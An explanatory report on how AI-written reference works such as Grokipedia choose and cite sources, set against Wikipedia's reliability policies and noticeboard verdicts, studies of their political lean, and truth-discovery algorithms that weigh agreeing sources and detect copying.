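# How AI systems that write reference works should judge the reliability of sources

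## What makes a source reliable, and for which claims?

An encyclopedia article or a research report is mostly about things its author did not see, so it depends on sources such as books, papers, news reports, official records and web pages. Deciding which sources to believe is an old practice that historians call source criticism. When Leopold von Ranke published a history of the Latin and Teutonic nations in 1824, he devoted a separate volume to examining the sources behind it. Until recently, people made nearly all such decisions for reference works. Now large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text to generate text, also write encyclopedia articles and research reports, choosing and citing the sources themselves.

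The clearest example so far is Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. By August 2026 it had over six million, according to *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026). Grok, xAI's language model, writes the articles and assembles their citations. Loreben Tuquero (2025) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact that Musk's team had told Grok to work through the top million Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete", and many of the early entries were close to copies. Readers cannot edit articles, but they can submit corrections through a form, and Grok decides whether to accept them. Outsiders can read and copy the whole site, which makes it unusually easy to study. For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded 883,858 articles,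 99.8% of the total, within three days of the launch.

### Reliability and credibility

The reliability of a source is how likely it is to be right about a given kind of claim, so a website has no single grade. Suppose a battery maker announces in a press release that its new cell went on sale on 3 March and lasts twice as long as any rival's. The release is very strong evidence for the date, because the company chose the date. It is weak evidence for the comparison, because the company earns money if people believe the claim and the reader cannot see the test methods. An outside testing laboratory would be a strong source on battery life but no better than a newspaper on the launch date.

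Official sources are also reliable for some claims and not others. Ryan McGrady (2025), in *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again*, asked Grok how Grokipedia ranks its sources and published the table it produced. For historical events, including the Russian invasion of Ukraine, the table listed Kremlin.ru as a high-priority source "for direct perspectives". McGrady notes that it is unclear how well Grok can explain its own workings, so the table may not describe what the system does. Either way, ranking sources by topic is a flawed rule. The Kremlin's site is excellent evidence of what the Russian government announced on a given day but poor evidence of what happened at the front, and a ranking by topic gives it the same priority for both.

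In *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News*, the journalist Charlie Savage (2026) published the reasons Grok gave when it reviewed a correction to a Grokipedia article about him. The disputed passage described a piece of reporting, criticism of it and a response, none of which had happened. Grok accepted a post on Savage's own website as reliable because it came from the subject of the article and concerned his professional output. Grok had also found that the dates in the passage did not fit. Relying on the post was sensible for this claim, since a reporter knows which stories he has written. If the dispute had been over whether a critic of Savage was right, the same reasoning would have let Savage settle it in his own favour.

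Slant is separate from reliability. McGrady gives the example of two writers who both think unicorns are not real, though one is sorry about it and the other is glad. Both are right on the facts, so either is a better source on unicorns than someone who believes in them.

Credibility is how believable a source seems to whoever is judging it. People often use the word to mean reliability, but credibility depends on the judge as well as the source. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026), which compares the sources that Wikipedia and Grokipedia cite, draws on the work of two information scientists. Wilson studied how people grant authority to sources whose claims they cannot verify, and Rieh showed that judgments of quality online depend on characteristics of the source and on credibility cues. Such cues might include a familiar name, a formal tone or a long list of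 references. They are useful because they often accompany careful work, but they mislead when a careless source has them or a careful source lacks them. For example, a retired engineer's bare personal page can be the best existing account of how a particular machine worked. A language model that judges a page by its address and prose is estimating credibility, and only testing can show whether its estimates track reliability.

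### Types of source, and when two sources count as two

Librarians and historians sort sources by their distance from the thing described. Wikipedia's no original research policy defines three kinds. Primary sources are original materials close to an event, often from people who took part, such as a witness's account of a traffic accident, a diary, or a scientific paper reporting its authors' own experiment. Secondary sources are at least one step removed from the event and analyse or interpret primary sources, as a review article does for the research papers in a field. Tertiary sources, such as encyclopedias and many introductory textbooks, summarise the other two kinds.

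Whether a source is primary or secondary depends on the statement as much as on the document. In the policy's example, a military historian's book on the Second World War is a secondary source about the war, but a primary source where the historian recalls serving in it. The labels don't rank quality. A primary source can be closest to the facts and also the most self-interested, while a secondary source adds judgment but can misread the material it draws on. Mehdizadeh and colleagues, who sort citations into eight categories such as academic, news and user-written, warn that their categories describe what a source is, not how accurate it is. They also show how easily a program can choose the wrong category. For example, a CNN report on YouTube is journalism, but a program that sorts by web address would group it with home videos.

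Two sources are independent if neither copied the other and they did not draw on the same origin. Independence decides how much agreement is worth. Take two sources that are each wrong about dates one time in ten. If their errors have nothing to do with each other, both will be wrong about the same date only one time in a hundred. If the second copied the first, both are wrong one time in ten, exactly as often as the first alone, and twenty further copies would not improve the odds. (Wikipedia's editors also call a source independent when it has no stake in its subject. That is a useful test, but a different one: two newspapers with no stake in a story may both have printed the same agency report.)

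Sources often copy one another, and the copying is hard to detect from the copies alone. Tuquero ran Grokipedia's article on Monday through a plagiarism checker and found a 96% match with Wikipedia's, so the two articles amount to one source. Other AI systems then cite Grokipedia. DiResta and Robertson report a March 2026 count by the analytics firm Ahrefs that found about 356,000 such citations, compared with about 25 million of Wikipedia. A claim can pass from Wikipedia to Grokipedia, then to a chatbot's answer, and then to a blog, and appear to have four independent sources. Only the claim's provenance, the record of where it came from and which sources it passed through, would show that it has one.

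### How a citation fails

A citation can be bad because its source is poor. Suppose an encyclopedia contains the sentence "The Marrick Point lighthouse entered service in 1874" and cites a travel forum post in which an anonymous visitor gave that date without saying how they knew it. The date may be correct, but a reader who follows the link has no better reason to believe it than before.

A good source can also be cited for a claim it doesn't contain. For example, a citation for the opening date of the Marrick Point lighthouse might link to a careful history of the coast's lighthouses from a university press. Its two pages on Marrick Point describe the lamp and the keeper's cottage but give no opening date. The sentence then lacks citation support, which means that the cited page doesn't contain what the sentence asserts.

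The remaining possibility is that a good source contains the claim but is wrong. The lighthouse history does give the year as 1874, and the encyclopedia reports it accurately. But the historian took the year from the foundation stone, and the harbour board's logbook shows that the keepers first lit the lamp in 1876, so the encyclopedia's sentence is false even though its citation is correct.

Tuquero's PolitiFact review of Grokipedia provides examples of a poor source, a good source that doesn't support the claim, and a good source that is wrong. Grokipedia's article on Adele's song "Hello" cited several Instagram reels with secondhand, unattributed commentary. Its article on the Canadian singer Feist said that her father died in May 2021 and cited a Vice ranking of indie rock songs from 2017. Vice may be a good source on indie rock, but a 2017 article could not support a claim about a death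 in 2021. PolitiFact was itself wrong when it reported an error in Grokipedia's account of the Nobel Prize ceremony, and it withdrew the point three weeks later because Grokipedia had been right. Anyone who cited the review for that point in November 2025 chose a careful source and represented it accurately, but still spread a mistake. PolitiFact's published correction is a reason to trust it more on the next claim.

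Support can also fail in ways less blatant than the Feist case. Grokipedia's entry on the military term "culminating point" cited the right book by Clausewitz but the wrong chapter. Bill Adair (2026), the journalist who founded PolitiFact, describes in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* an article that merged him with a baseball coach of the same name. A baseball almanac could be accurate about the coach and still support no claim about the journalist. Combining sources can cause a subtler failure. Wikipedia's policy counts a source as direct support only if the information is explicitly present in it, and forbids joining facts from two sources to reach a conclusion that neither contains. Language models easily produce such conclusions. For example, if one book dates the Marrick Point light to 1874 and another dates its neighbour to 1880, neither book supports calling Marrick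 Point "the first lighthouse on the coast", because there may have been an older one.

The three faults need different checks. Someone has to judge how reliable the forum is to catch a poor source. Missing support can be caught by comparing the page with the sentence, which takes no knowledge of lighthouses, but a system could pass this check every time while citing nothing but forums. The false date can be found only by consulting another source, independent of the first, so it usually takes the most work to find.

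AI systems also invent details, but this may be a smaller problem than people assume. Adair counted 32 errors in Grokipedia's other article, the one that really is about the journalist, and judged that Grok had made up the detail in only seven of them. The other 25 therefore arose in some other way, though this is one person's count of one article.

### How an AI author comes to cite a page

The basic method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model fetches documents and then writes an answer from them. The simplest systems turn the question into a query, search once, and write from the passages that match best. A research agent plans and runs many searches, using what it reads to decide what to search for next, and then writes a report with citations. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) is the AI company Anthropic's account of one such agent,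 built on its Claude models. Several other sites retell that account, but they all rely on the same article, so together they count as one source. It is a good source on how Anthropic built its system and a weaker one on how well the system works.

An AI system that writes reference works starts by searching for sources. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent* explains that in Anthropic's design, a lead agent analyses the request, devises a strategy and starts several sub-agents that search in parallel. Choosing a query already requires judgment, because a query about the benefits of a drug returns different pages from a query about trials of it. The system is also limited to what its search can find. McGrady observes that Grokipedia relies on what is available on the open web, and doubts whether Grok has access to books and articles that are not online.

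An agent usually opens search results from near the top of the list, and their order partly reflects how hard a site's owners have worked to be found. According to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic's human testers noticed that early agents consistently chose content farms, which mass-produce pages to attract search traffic, over authoritative sources that ranked lower, such as academic PDFs and personal blogs. Adding rules of thumb about source quality to the agents' instructions helped. Anthropic also used a language model to grade the agents' reports, partly on source quality, but Aktagon's *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2026), a paraphrase of Anthropic's article, gives the content farms as an example of a problem that automation misses but people notice.

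An author can learn most about a source by reading it, including who wrote the page, when, and whether the writer had evidence or was repeating someone else. In a system with many agents, the agent that writes may never see these details. According to ZenML's *Building production multi-agent research systems with Claude*, Anthropic's sub-agents condense what they find before passing it to the lead agent. If a sub-agent reports a claim but omits that it came from a press release, the lead agent cannot weigh the claim properly.

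When the model writes, it has to decide whether to state a claim as fact, attribute it to someone, present it alongside a conflicting claim, or leave it out. It may also include a claim it learned in training and has no source page for.

Last, the system attaches the citations. Anthropic gave this job to a separate agent, which goes through the documents and the finished report to find where each citation belongs. This can work well, and it gives the system another chance to notice that a page does not support a sentence. But when a citation is added after the sentence is written, it shows only that the system matched the page to the sentence, which may have come from somewhere else. If the match is loose, the cited page can be on the right subject without containing the fact. The Feist citation looks like an example of this, though xAI has not explained how it arose.

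### One habit of judgment

A Wikipedia volunteer who trusts a poor source too much damages the articles they edit, and other editors with different habits may object. When one AI system writes every article, the same mistake appears wherever the source is relevant. Suppose an encyclopedia has six million articles with ten citations each, and its model overrates one kind of website that accounts for 1% of those citations. The encyclopedia then has 600,000 bad citations, all with the same flaw. Adding more articles would not average out the error, though it might if each article had a different author.

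There is some evidence that Grokipedia is regular in this way. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared its biographies of 1,614 American politicians with Wikipedia's. Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it for nine in ten Republicans and about half of Democrats. Among the 1,022 politicians with congressional voting records, the author's apparent conservatism rose linearly with the politician's own, about twice as steeply as on Wikipedia. This concerns tone rather than sources, but we would expect such a pattern from a single author with a fixed disposition. Mehdizadeh and colleagues found something similar in citations. In 1,000 matched pairs of heavily edited articles, Grokipedia's citations grew almost in proportion to article length, while the density of Wikipedia's varied much more.

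Wikipedia's volunteers follow common rules about sources and share some blind spots, so their mistakes are not fully independent either. A habit shared by all of an AI system's agents is also easier to change than the separate habits of thousands of volunteers. Anthropic changed which sources its agents preferred by adding to their instructions, and no one can do that to a community of volunteers. But whoever controls the instructions can just as easily make every article worse at once, and McGrady argues that Grokipedia's owner has the final say over its content.

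## How does Wikipedia decide which sources to trust?

Wikipedia's volunteer editors decide which sources to trust by arguing about them in public, with no chief editor to rule on them. Over more than two decades, they have turned the results into written rules. Editors of each of the more than 300 language editions set their own rules. This section describes the English edition, which has the most complete record of decisions about sources.

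### Three rules and four tests

Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires that readers be able to check that a statement comes from a reliable, published source. Even an editor who is certain of a fact can't add it until someone has published it. Whoever adds a statement has to show that it has a source, and other editors may delete it if it doesn't. An older version of the policy described the standard as "verifiability, not truth". Anonymous volunteers can apply this standard because they can all check the same sources, even though they have no way to test one another's expertise.

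The ban on original research, described earlier, stops editors from getting round this rule by drawing their own conclusions from well-cited facts. Editors can't include even a correct conclusion until a published source has drawn it.

Both of these rules depend on a third, that sources must be reliable, and a separate guideline explains how to judge that. Editors look for editorial control, meaning that someone other than the writer checks the work before publication, so blogs, forum posts and most wikis fail. Editors make an exception for established experts if independent publishers have already published their work in the field. A page about a machine by a retired engineer who had not published elsewhere would fail, even if it were the best account in existence.

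Editors also count published corrections in a publisher's favour. They consider whether the source has a stake in the subject. If a newspaper reprints a press release almost unchanged, editors treat the article as a press release, because the text still comes from someone with a stake in the subject.

The last test is whether the source fits the claim. According to Wikipedia's *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, editors accept Amazon for a book's release date but reject its user reviews entirely, and a newspaper that is reliable on politics may not be reliable on philosophy. Editors also demand stronger sourcing for more surprising claims. A claim that contradicts the prevailing view in a field, or a reported remark that seems out of character, needs several high-quality sources.

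Editors infer reliability from a publisher's methods and reputation rather than from an error rate, because nobody has counted the mistakes of most publishers. Every verdict is therefore an estimate, and critics can argue that reputation depends on politics.

### Medicine and living people

The rules are stricter for claims that could hurt someone. Wikipedia's guideline *Identifying reliable sources (medicine)* requires published secondary sources that reflect current knowledge for all biomedical information, because people use Wikipedia to look up health information. The rule applies to each biomedical statement, whatever the article is about. Wiki Education's *When do these MEDRS guidelines apply?*, a training page for student editors, suggests asking whether a reader could use a statement to draw conclusions about their own health. If a footballer's biography says a diet cured his arthritis,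 only that sentence needs a medical source.

Wiki Education's *Poor medical sources* teaches students to avoid nearly all medical journal papers except reviews. This applies even to papers by top researchers in top journals. A single trial can mislead by chance, while a review considers it alongside other trials. An AI author that ranks sources by prestige would get this wrong, because it would put a new trial in a famous journal near the top.

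Wikipedia's policy on biographies of living persons requires editors to delete poorly sourced contentious material immediately, without discussing it first, even if it is flattering. They can't include claims that only tabloids have printed, or use court records or other public documents to support claims about a person. If reliable sources give different birth dates, editors must list them all rather than pick the one they think is most likely.

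Wikipedia allows people to be used as sources on themselves if the material isn't unduly self-serving, makes no claims about others, leaves no reasonable doubt that it is authentic, and isn't the main basis of the article. In the Grokipedia dispute described earlier, these conditions would allow Charlie Savage's post about which stories he had written, but not a post in which he judged his critics.

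### From complaint to verdict

Editors make most judgments about sources while editing articles, and don't record them as verdicts. When they disagree, they can take the source to the reliable sources noticeboard, a public discussion page. In a typical case from *Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 353* (2021), an editor pointed out that articles cited the news site Newsblaze 348 times, although some editors doubted its quality. The editor offered four options: generally reliable, no consensus, generally unreliable, or so unreliable that editors should deprecate it, which means prohibiting its use in most cases.

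For a more binding answer, editors open a request for comment, a formal discussion that anyone in the community can join. At the end, someone writes a closing statement assessing what the participants agreed on. Only a newer request for comment can overturn that statement, unless it is clearly out of date.

The perennial sources list, which editors started in 2018, collects the results. A source qualifies for the list after one uninterrupted request for comment on the noticeboard, or after two significant discussions. A discussion with only two participants counts as significant if the source's name is in the heading of a noticeboard thread. A verdict can therefore rest on the views of a hundred people or a handful, and readers have to check the linked discussions to find out which.

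*Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues, 2026) counts the web domains in each of the list's five categories as of March 2023.

| Category | Meaning | What happens when an editor cites it | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Editors trust it in most cases within its areas of expertise | Others need a strong argument to exclude it | 184 |
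| No consensus | Editors disagreed, or trust it only in some circumstances | They judge each use separately | 137 |
| Generally unreliable | Editors find it questionable in most cases | They normally replace it, and never accept it on a living person | 178 |
| Deprecated | A request for comment agreed on a general prohibition | A filter may show a warning, which the editor can dismiss | 125 |
| Blacklisted | Someone abused it persistently, usually by spamming links | The software blocks the edit unless the link has an exemption | 569 |

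The table does not show that most sources are bad, because editors discuss a source when somebody doubts it, and an excellent journal may never come up. Spam networks also inflate the blacklist. The entry for one operator of content farms covers more than 40 sites. Most citations fall outside the list. *What did Elon change?*, which uses the list to score Grokipedia, found that sources with the top verdict account for only 12.7% of Wikipedia's citations.

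Even when the list rates a source as generally reliable, editors still have to decide how much weight it deserves on a given point, and they can reject its opinion pieces as evidence of fact. They can also use deprecated sources for some purposes. Editors deprecated the left-wing site Occupy Democrats in 2018, but according to Wikipedia's perennial sources list, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources/6*, they can still cite it to show what its writers think. Only the blacklist comes close to a ban, and its main purpose is to stop spam.

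Editors sometimes correct their own procedural mistakes. In 2019, after a request for comment, they deprecated a batch of sites associated with Russian disinformation, including the broadcaster 112 Ukraine. A year later, editors noticed that nobody in that discussion had examined 112 Ukraine. They then discussed it and agreed that it was generally unreliable, but did not agree to deprecate it. They removed it from the blacklist.

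### The Anti-Defamation League

Wikipedia's treatment of the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and tracks hate groups, illustrates the full process. In May 2024 the ADL's entry in Wikipedia's source list was still based on a 2020 request for comment. Editors considered the ADL generally reliable, including on extremism in the United States, but wanted articles to name it when they repeated its labels for people and groups. Some editors already thought it was biased on Israel and the Palestinians.

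A new discussion had begun that April, covering the ADL's reliability on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and on antisemitism, and its database of hate symbols. Critics cited a change in the ADL's methods that led it to classify pro-Palestinian protests as antisemitic incidents, and statements by its chief executive that its own staff had criticised. They also thought it used too broad a definition of antisemitism. Other participants defended the ADL in every context. About 120 editors took part over two months.

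*Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*, by Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025), explains that Wikipedia separates having a viewpoint from misrepresenting facts, so a biased source can still be reliable. Most of these researchers work for the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia. The administrator who assessed the discussion therefore had to find a problem of accuracy, not just bias, and concluded that there was substantial evidence the ADL had published misinformation about the conflict without retracting it.

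In June 2024, Wikipedia's editors downgraded the Anti-Defamation League (ADL) to generally unreliable on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, including where the conflict overlaps with antisemitism. They still considered it roughly reliable on antisemitism unconnected with Israel or Zionism. They accepted the ADL's hate symbols database as evidence that a symbol exists, but not for the symbol's history.

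The ADL called the decision part of a campaign to delegitimise it, and more than 40 Jewish organisations objected. The Wikimedia Foundation answered that it does not intervene in such decisions. Anyone can read the volunteers' arguments and see how they led to the decision, but critics of the list fairly complain that outsiders can't tell who the volunteers are or what they know about the subject.

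### Does the system work?

*Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues, 2023) tracks citations in the English edition from 2010 to 2020. It covers 20,000 random articles and the 10,000 most viewed, about 27 million saved versions in total, and gives each version two scores. "Reference need" is the percentage of sentences needing a citation that don't have one. A machine-learning classifier identifies the sentences that need one, for example because they contain statistics. If 40 sentences in an article need a citation and 15 of them lack one, its reference need is 15/40, or 37.5%. "Reference risk" is the percentage of citations that lead to a deprecated or blacklisted source. If two of an article's 50 citations lead to such sources, its reference risk is 4%.

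Reference need fell by about 20 percentage points over the decade, until more than 60% of the sentences that needed a citation had one. Reference risk stayed below 1% throughout. The risk began to fall in the random articles in 2018, the year the list appeared, but it had been falling in the most viewed articles since 2016, so the list can't fully explain the decline.

The stronger evidence for the list is that citations to a source get removed sooner after editors deprecate or blacklist it. The median citation lasted 146 days before removal in the year before that decision, and 45 days in the year after. Baigutanova and colleagues left the *Daily Mail* and *The Sun* out of this analysis because editors had debated their status so often.

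Another of the study's results makes it less likely that this before-and-after difference reflects a general clean-up. The share of articles citing at least one deprecated or blacklisted domain dropped from 0.95% before the list existed to 0.17% afterwards. For an outside list of 791 false, misleading or satirical news sites, the share was 0.65% both times. Editors evidently removed the sources that had a verdict and left the rest alone. This is good evidence that verdicts change behaviour, and it also suggests that much depends on somebody raising a source in the first place.

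These figures don't measure whether the editors' verdicts are right, because the study defines a bad source as one on the editors' own list. If the editors had deprecated an accurate newspaper, removing it would have counted as an improvement. The study also doesn't check whether sources support the claims they are cited for.

D'Ignazi and colleagues tested whether everyday editing agrees with the formal verdicts. They described each domain by 52 features of its editing history, such as how many articles had cited it and how long it had stayed in them, and trained a program to predict whether it was listed as reliable or unreliable. In English and other large editions, the program scored about 0.80 out of 1 on macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives both classes equal weight. The time a domain stayed in articles was one of the best predictors. This suggests that editors' everyday decisions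 tend to agree with the formal verdicts, although some of the agreement must arise because editors delete sources that have a bad verdict.

The system seems to work best where many people are watching. Baigutanova and colleagues found no deprecated or blacklisted sources in the ten most viewed articles in each topic. Biographies were among the topics with the highest reference risk, despite the strict policy on living people. In medium-sized language editions, D'Ignazi and colleagues' score fell to 0.65. Only about a dozen other editions have their own list, usually a short one, and sources that one edition has rejected often remain in use in another.

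### Does the list follow politics or accuracy?

Larry Sanger co-founded Wikipedia and is now one of its best-known critics. According to DiResta, in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, Sanger argues that editors accept CNN and *The Washington Post* but avoid *The Federalist* and *The Epoch Times* because of partisan bias, and he wants Wikipedia to abolish its "source blacklists". This summary of his views comes from an opponent of the proposal. The Media Research Center, an American conservative group, made a similar charge in 2025.

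The pattern critics describe is real. Editors rate CNN, MS NOW and *The New York Times* as generally reliable. They rate *The Federalist* and *The Daily Wire* as generally unreliable, and they have deprecated *The Daily Caller*, Newsmax and One America News. Defenders usually reply that these conservative outlets have worse records on accuracy. They can also point to left-wing outlets with bad ratings, including Occupy Democrats, AlterNet and the Daily Kos, and to *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Daily Telegraph*, which have conservative opinion pages and are rated generally reliable. These examples show that editors don't blacklist every right-leaning outlet, but not that they hold both sides to the same standard.

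Fox News is a harder case. In 2010 editors judged it biased but generally reliable. In 2020 they withdrew that verdict for science and politics, citing the network's coverage of the COVID-19 pandemic and climate change and its reports of "no-go zones" for non-Muslims in British cities. By June 2024 they rated it generally unreliable on both topics. These complaints concern accuracy, as the rules require, but some editors argued that any large news organisation regularly makes errors, and a list of one outlet's errors can't show whether it makes more than its rivals.

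We would need to know the outlets' error rates to tell which explanation is right. Researchers could draw several hundred factual claims from each of fifty outlets, remove the outlets' names, and have checkers of differing politics compare the claims with court records, official statistics and later events. Sanger's charge would gain support if Wikipedia's editors rated right-leaning outlets as less reliable than left-leaning outlets with the same error rate. If the ratings matched error rates regardless of politics, the defenders would be right. A simpler experiment would show editors the same record of errors and corrections under different outlet names.

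The existing studies use ratings of outlets instead, which makes them weaker evidence. Yang and Colavizza (2022), in *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia*, scored the news outlets that Wikipedia cited in May 2020 by the politics of their Facebook followers, from −2 for very liberal to 2 for very conservative. The average across 4.9 million citations was −0.51, a moderate liberal lean that appeared in every broad subject area. The lean did not shrink when the researchers controlled for factual reliability using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, as it should have if editors leaned left only because they preferred accurate outlets.

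That result somewhat weakens the accuracy defence. The scores describe an outlet's audience rather than its reporting, and the reliability ratings are coarse. Editors may also cite an outlet more often because it publishes more or has a free archive. Zero may not be the right point of comparison either. Editors can only cite what exists, so Johnson and colleagues advise researchers to distinguish a lean in Wikipedia's choice of sources from a lean in the sources available.

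People who aren't bound by Wikipedia's rules show a similar lean in the sources they cite. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (2025) examined Community Notes, in which users of the social network X write corrections to posts. Among the cited sources that had a bias rating, about 52% leaned left and 14% leaned right. Wikipedia's editors are therefore unlikely to be the only cause of the lean, although volunteers who like checking facts may lean left on both sites.

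*Affective and interactional polarization align across countries* (2023) provides the most direct support for the accuracy defence. In all six countries with data, including the United States, Germany and Italy, Twitter users on the political right linked to news sites with lower reliability scores than users on the left did. The scores came from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Its agreement with Wikipedia's editors is some evidence that their ratings are accurate, but the two aren't independent checks if they share the same idea of good journalism.

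Inaccuracy probably explains most of the lowest ratings, where editors could point to conspiracy theories and invented stories. For outlets nearer the middle, such as Fox News, there is too little evidence to rule out a double standard.

### What an AI author could copy

Wikipedia's written criteria would be easy for an AI system to adopt. A language model can apply the conditions for citing people as sources about themselves, or the rule against relying on single medical trials, including on pages that no volunteer ever visits. It could also rate sources by topic and period, as Wikipedia's editors do. They rate the technology site CNET as generally reliable until October 2020, when a new owner took over, and as generally unreliable from November 2022, when it began publishing error-filled articles written by AI. A single score for the whole site would be wrong for one of those periods.

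Copying the verdicts themselves is riskier. They go out of date, and most entries on the list count as stale after four calendar years without a noticeboard discussion of the source. They also apply mostly to whole publications, whereas under the verifiability policy reliability also depends on the individual work, its author and its publisher. An AI author would still have to judge the specific page it wants to use, and the many sources that have no verdict.

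The argument that leads to a verdict is much harder to reproduce. In the ADL case, people who disagreed strongly had reasons to look for evidence the other side had missed, and someone then had to justify the outcome in writing. An AI system could run a debate between copies of one model, but copies with the same training and search results will tend to overlook the same things.

People also learn by working alongside each other. Baigutanova and colleagues compared new editors who had worked on an article on the same day as an experienced editor with similar newcomers who had not. In the random articles, the first group's later edits added fewer unsourced sentences and fewer risky citations. The differences were small, and the matching can't rule out that more careful newcomers choose busier articles. Still, working alongside others is one way a standard can spread without anyone writing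 it down, and a model can't learn it that way once its training has finished.

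## Can reliability be calculated from how far sources agree?

Wikipedia's editors judge publishers largely by reputation. Computer scientists have tried to estimate how often sources are wrong from the sources' own claims, using algorithms known as truth discovery. They compare many sources' answers to the same questions, and estimate at the same time which answers are true and which sources are usually right. An AI author could use these algorithms on sources that no editor has discussed.

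The difficulty is that we need to know which claims are true to measure a source's accuracy, and we need to know which sources are accurate to decide which claims are true. Truth discovery starts with a guess and improves it:

1. Give every source the same trust.
2. For each question, add up the trust of the sources behind each answer, and convert the totals into probabilities.
3. Rescore each source by the average probability of its answers.
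4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new scores until they stop changing.

*Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) gives an example in which three sources list the employers of five computer scientists. For four of the scientists, at least two sources agree. The first source agrees with the majority all four times, the second three times and the third twice. For the fifth scientist, each source names a different employer, so a simple vote is tied. After the algorithm rescores the sources, it picks the first source's answer, which is correct.

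### How much weight should a source get?

Suppose the lighthouse at Marrick Point entered service in either 1874 or 1876, and we have no reason yet to prefer one date. A source that is right with probability p gives 1876. If 1876 is correct, the chance of the source giving it was p. If 1874 is correct, the source made a mistake, and the chance of that was 1 − p. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, multiplies the odds we started with by the ratio of those two chances:

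odds on 1876 after = odds on 1876 before × p / (1 − p)

Each further independent source multiplies the odds again. To replace multiplication with simpler addition, truth discovery methods take logarithms and give a source with accuracy p a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)). The weight is 0 for a source that is right half the time, 0.85 for an accuracy of 0.7, and 2.2 for an accuracy of 0.9. A source that is usually wrong on yes-or-no questions gets a negative weight, because its answer is evidence for the opposite.

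Suppose that a county history with an accuracy of 0.9 gives 1876, while three guidebooks with an accuracy of 0.7 give 1874. The history contributes a factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9 in favour of 1876, and each guidebook contributes a factor of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, in favour of 1874. If the guidebooks are independent, their factors multiply to about 12.7, so the evidence favours 1874 by 12.7 to 9, a probability of about 59%. If two of the guidebooks copied the third, all three together contribute only 2.33, and the evidence favours 1876 by 9 to 2.33, a probability of about 79%. The more probable date therefore depends on whether the guidebooks copied, even when the accuracy of each source stays the same.

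Agreement is stronger evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. If a question has n possible wrong answers, all equally likely, Dong and colleagues' weight becomes ln(np/(1 − p)). With ten possible wrong dates instead of one, the odds would favor the three independent guidebooks over the history by about 141 to 1, because three people guessing wrongly would rarely pick the same year. The formula fails when one mistake is much more likely than the others. For example, a wrong date carved on a foundation stone could mislead all three writers separately.

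### How shared mistakes reveal copying

Two good sources will often agree because they are both right, so agreement alone is weak evidence of copying. Shared mistakes are much stronger evidence, which is why teachers suspect copying when two exam papers contain the same strange error. For example, if two sources are each right 90% of the time and work independently, both will give the right answer to 81% of questions. If one copies everything from the other, that rises to 90%, so a shared correct answer hardly changes the odds of copying. But if each question has ten equally likely wrong answers, independent sources will give the same wrong answer to only one question in 1,000, compared with one in ten if one copies the other. One shared mistake therefore multiplies the odds of copying by 100.

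Dong and colleagues infer which of two sources copied the other by comparing the accuracy of the claims the two share with the accuracy of each source's other claims. If an error-prone website is unusually accurate on exactly the entries it shares with another site, it probably copied them from that site. The algorithm then gives a claim less weight the more likely it is that its source copied it. It has to do this from the first round, because otherwise a widely copied claim wins the first vote, and the sources that share it then appear to share only correct answers.

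Some kinds of dependence are harder to find. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that several sources may copy the same original, or copy it through a chain of other sources. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) notes that a source can also depend on another by choosing to contradict it, as happens in politics.

Dong and colleagues tested these methods on author lists from 877 online bookshops, checking the results against the covers of 100 books. In *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015), Li, Dong and colleagues used 38 websites with flight information and 55 with stock-market data. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from a plain vote, from a method that weights sources by accuracy, and from a similar method that also looks for copying.

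| Method | Book authors | Flights | Stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 71% | 86.4% | 90.8% |
| Weighted by accuracy | 79% | 83.3% | 93.0% |
| Weighted by accuracy and copying | 87% | 94.3% | 89.2% |

For flight data, weighting websites by accuracy gave worse results than a plain vote. Groups of websites were sharing the same poor data, and the algorithm counted their agreement as evidence of accuracy. One group of four websites was right only 53% of the time. When Li and colleagues kept only one website from each group, the accuracy of even the plain vote rose to 92.7%.

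Copy detection made the results worse on the stock data. The algorithm treated numbers very close to the truth as mistakes, so it flagged websites as copying when they had only given similar figures. An AI author could easily make the same mistake with two historians who both round a death toll to the nearest thousand.

A source that many others copy isn't necessarily reliable. When Dong and colleagues took a vote among only the bookshops that others probably copied most, the winning answer was right for just 58% of the books.

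### Goldman on agreeing experts

The same problem arises when the sources are people. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman imagines a novice who has to choose between disagreeing experts without being able to judge their arguments. He argues that the novice isn't justified in siding with the larger group just because it is larger. His extreme case is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers add no evidence, however many there are, because they would have agreed even if the guru were wrong.

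Under Bayes' rule, a follower's agreement multiplies the odds that the guru is right by the chance that the follower would agree if the guru were right, divided by the chance that they would agree if the guru were wrong. For a blind follower both chances are 1, so the odds stay the same. If a student accepts everything true that a teacher says but would notice half of the teacher's mistakes, the student's agreement multiplies the odds by 1/0.5, which doubles them. Goldman therefore doesn't require experts to be completely independent. An extra expert's agreement counts if they would have been less likely to agree with a false claim than with a true one.

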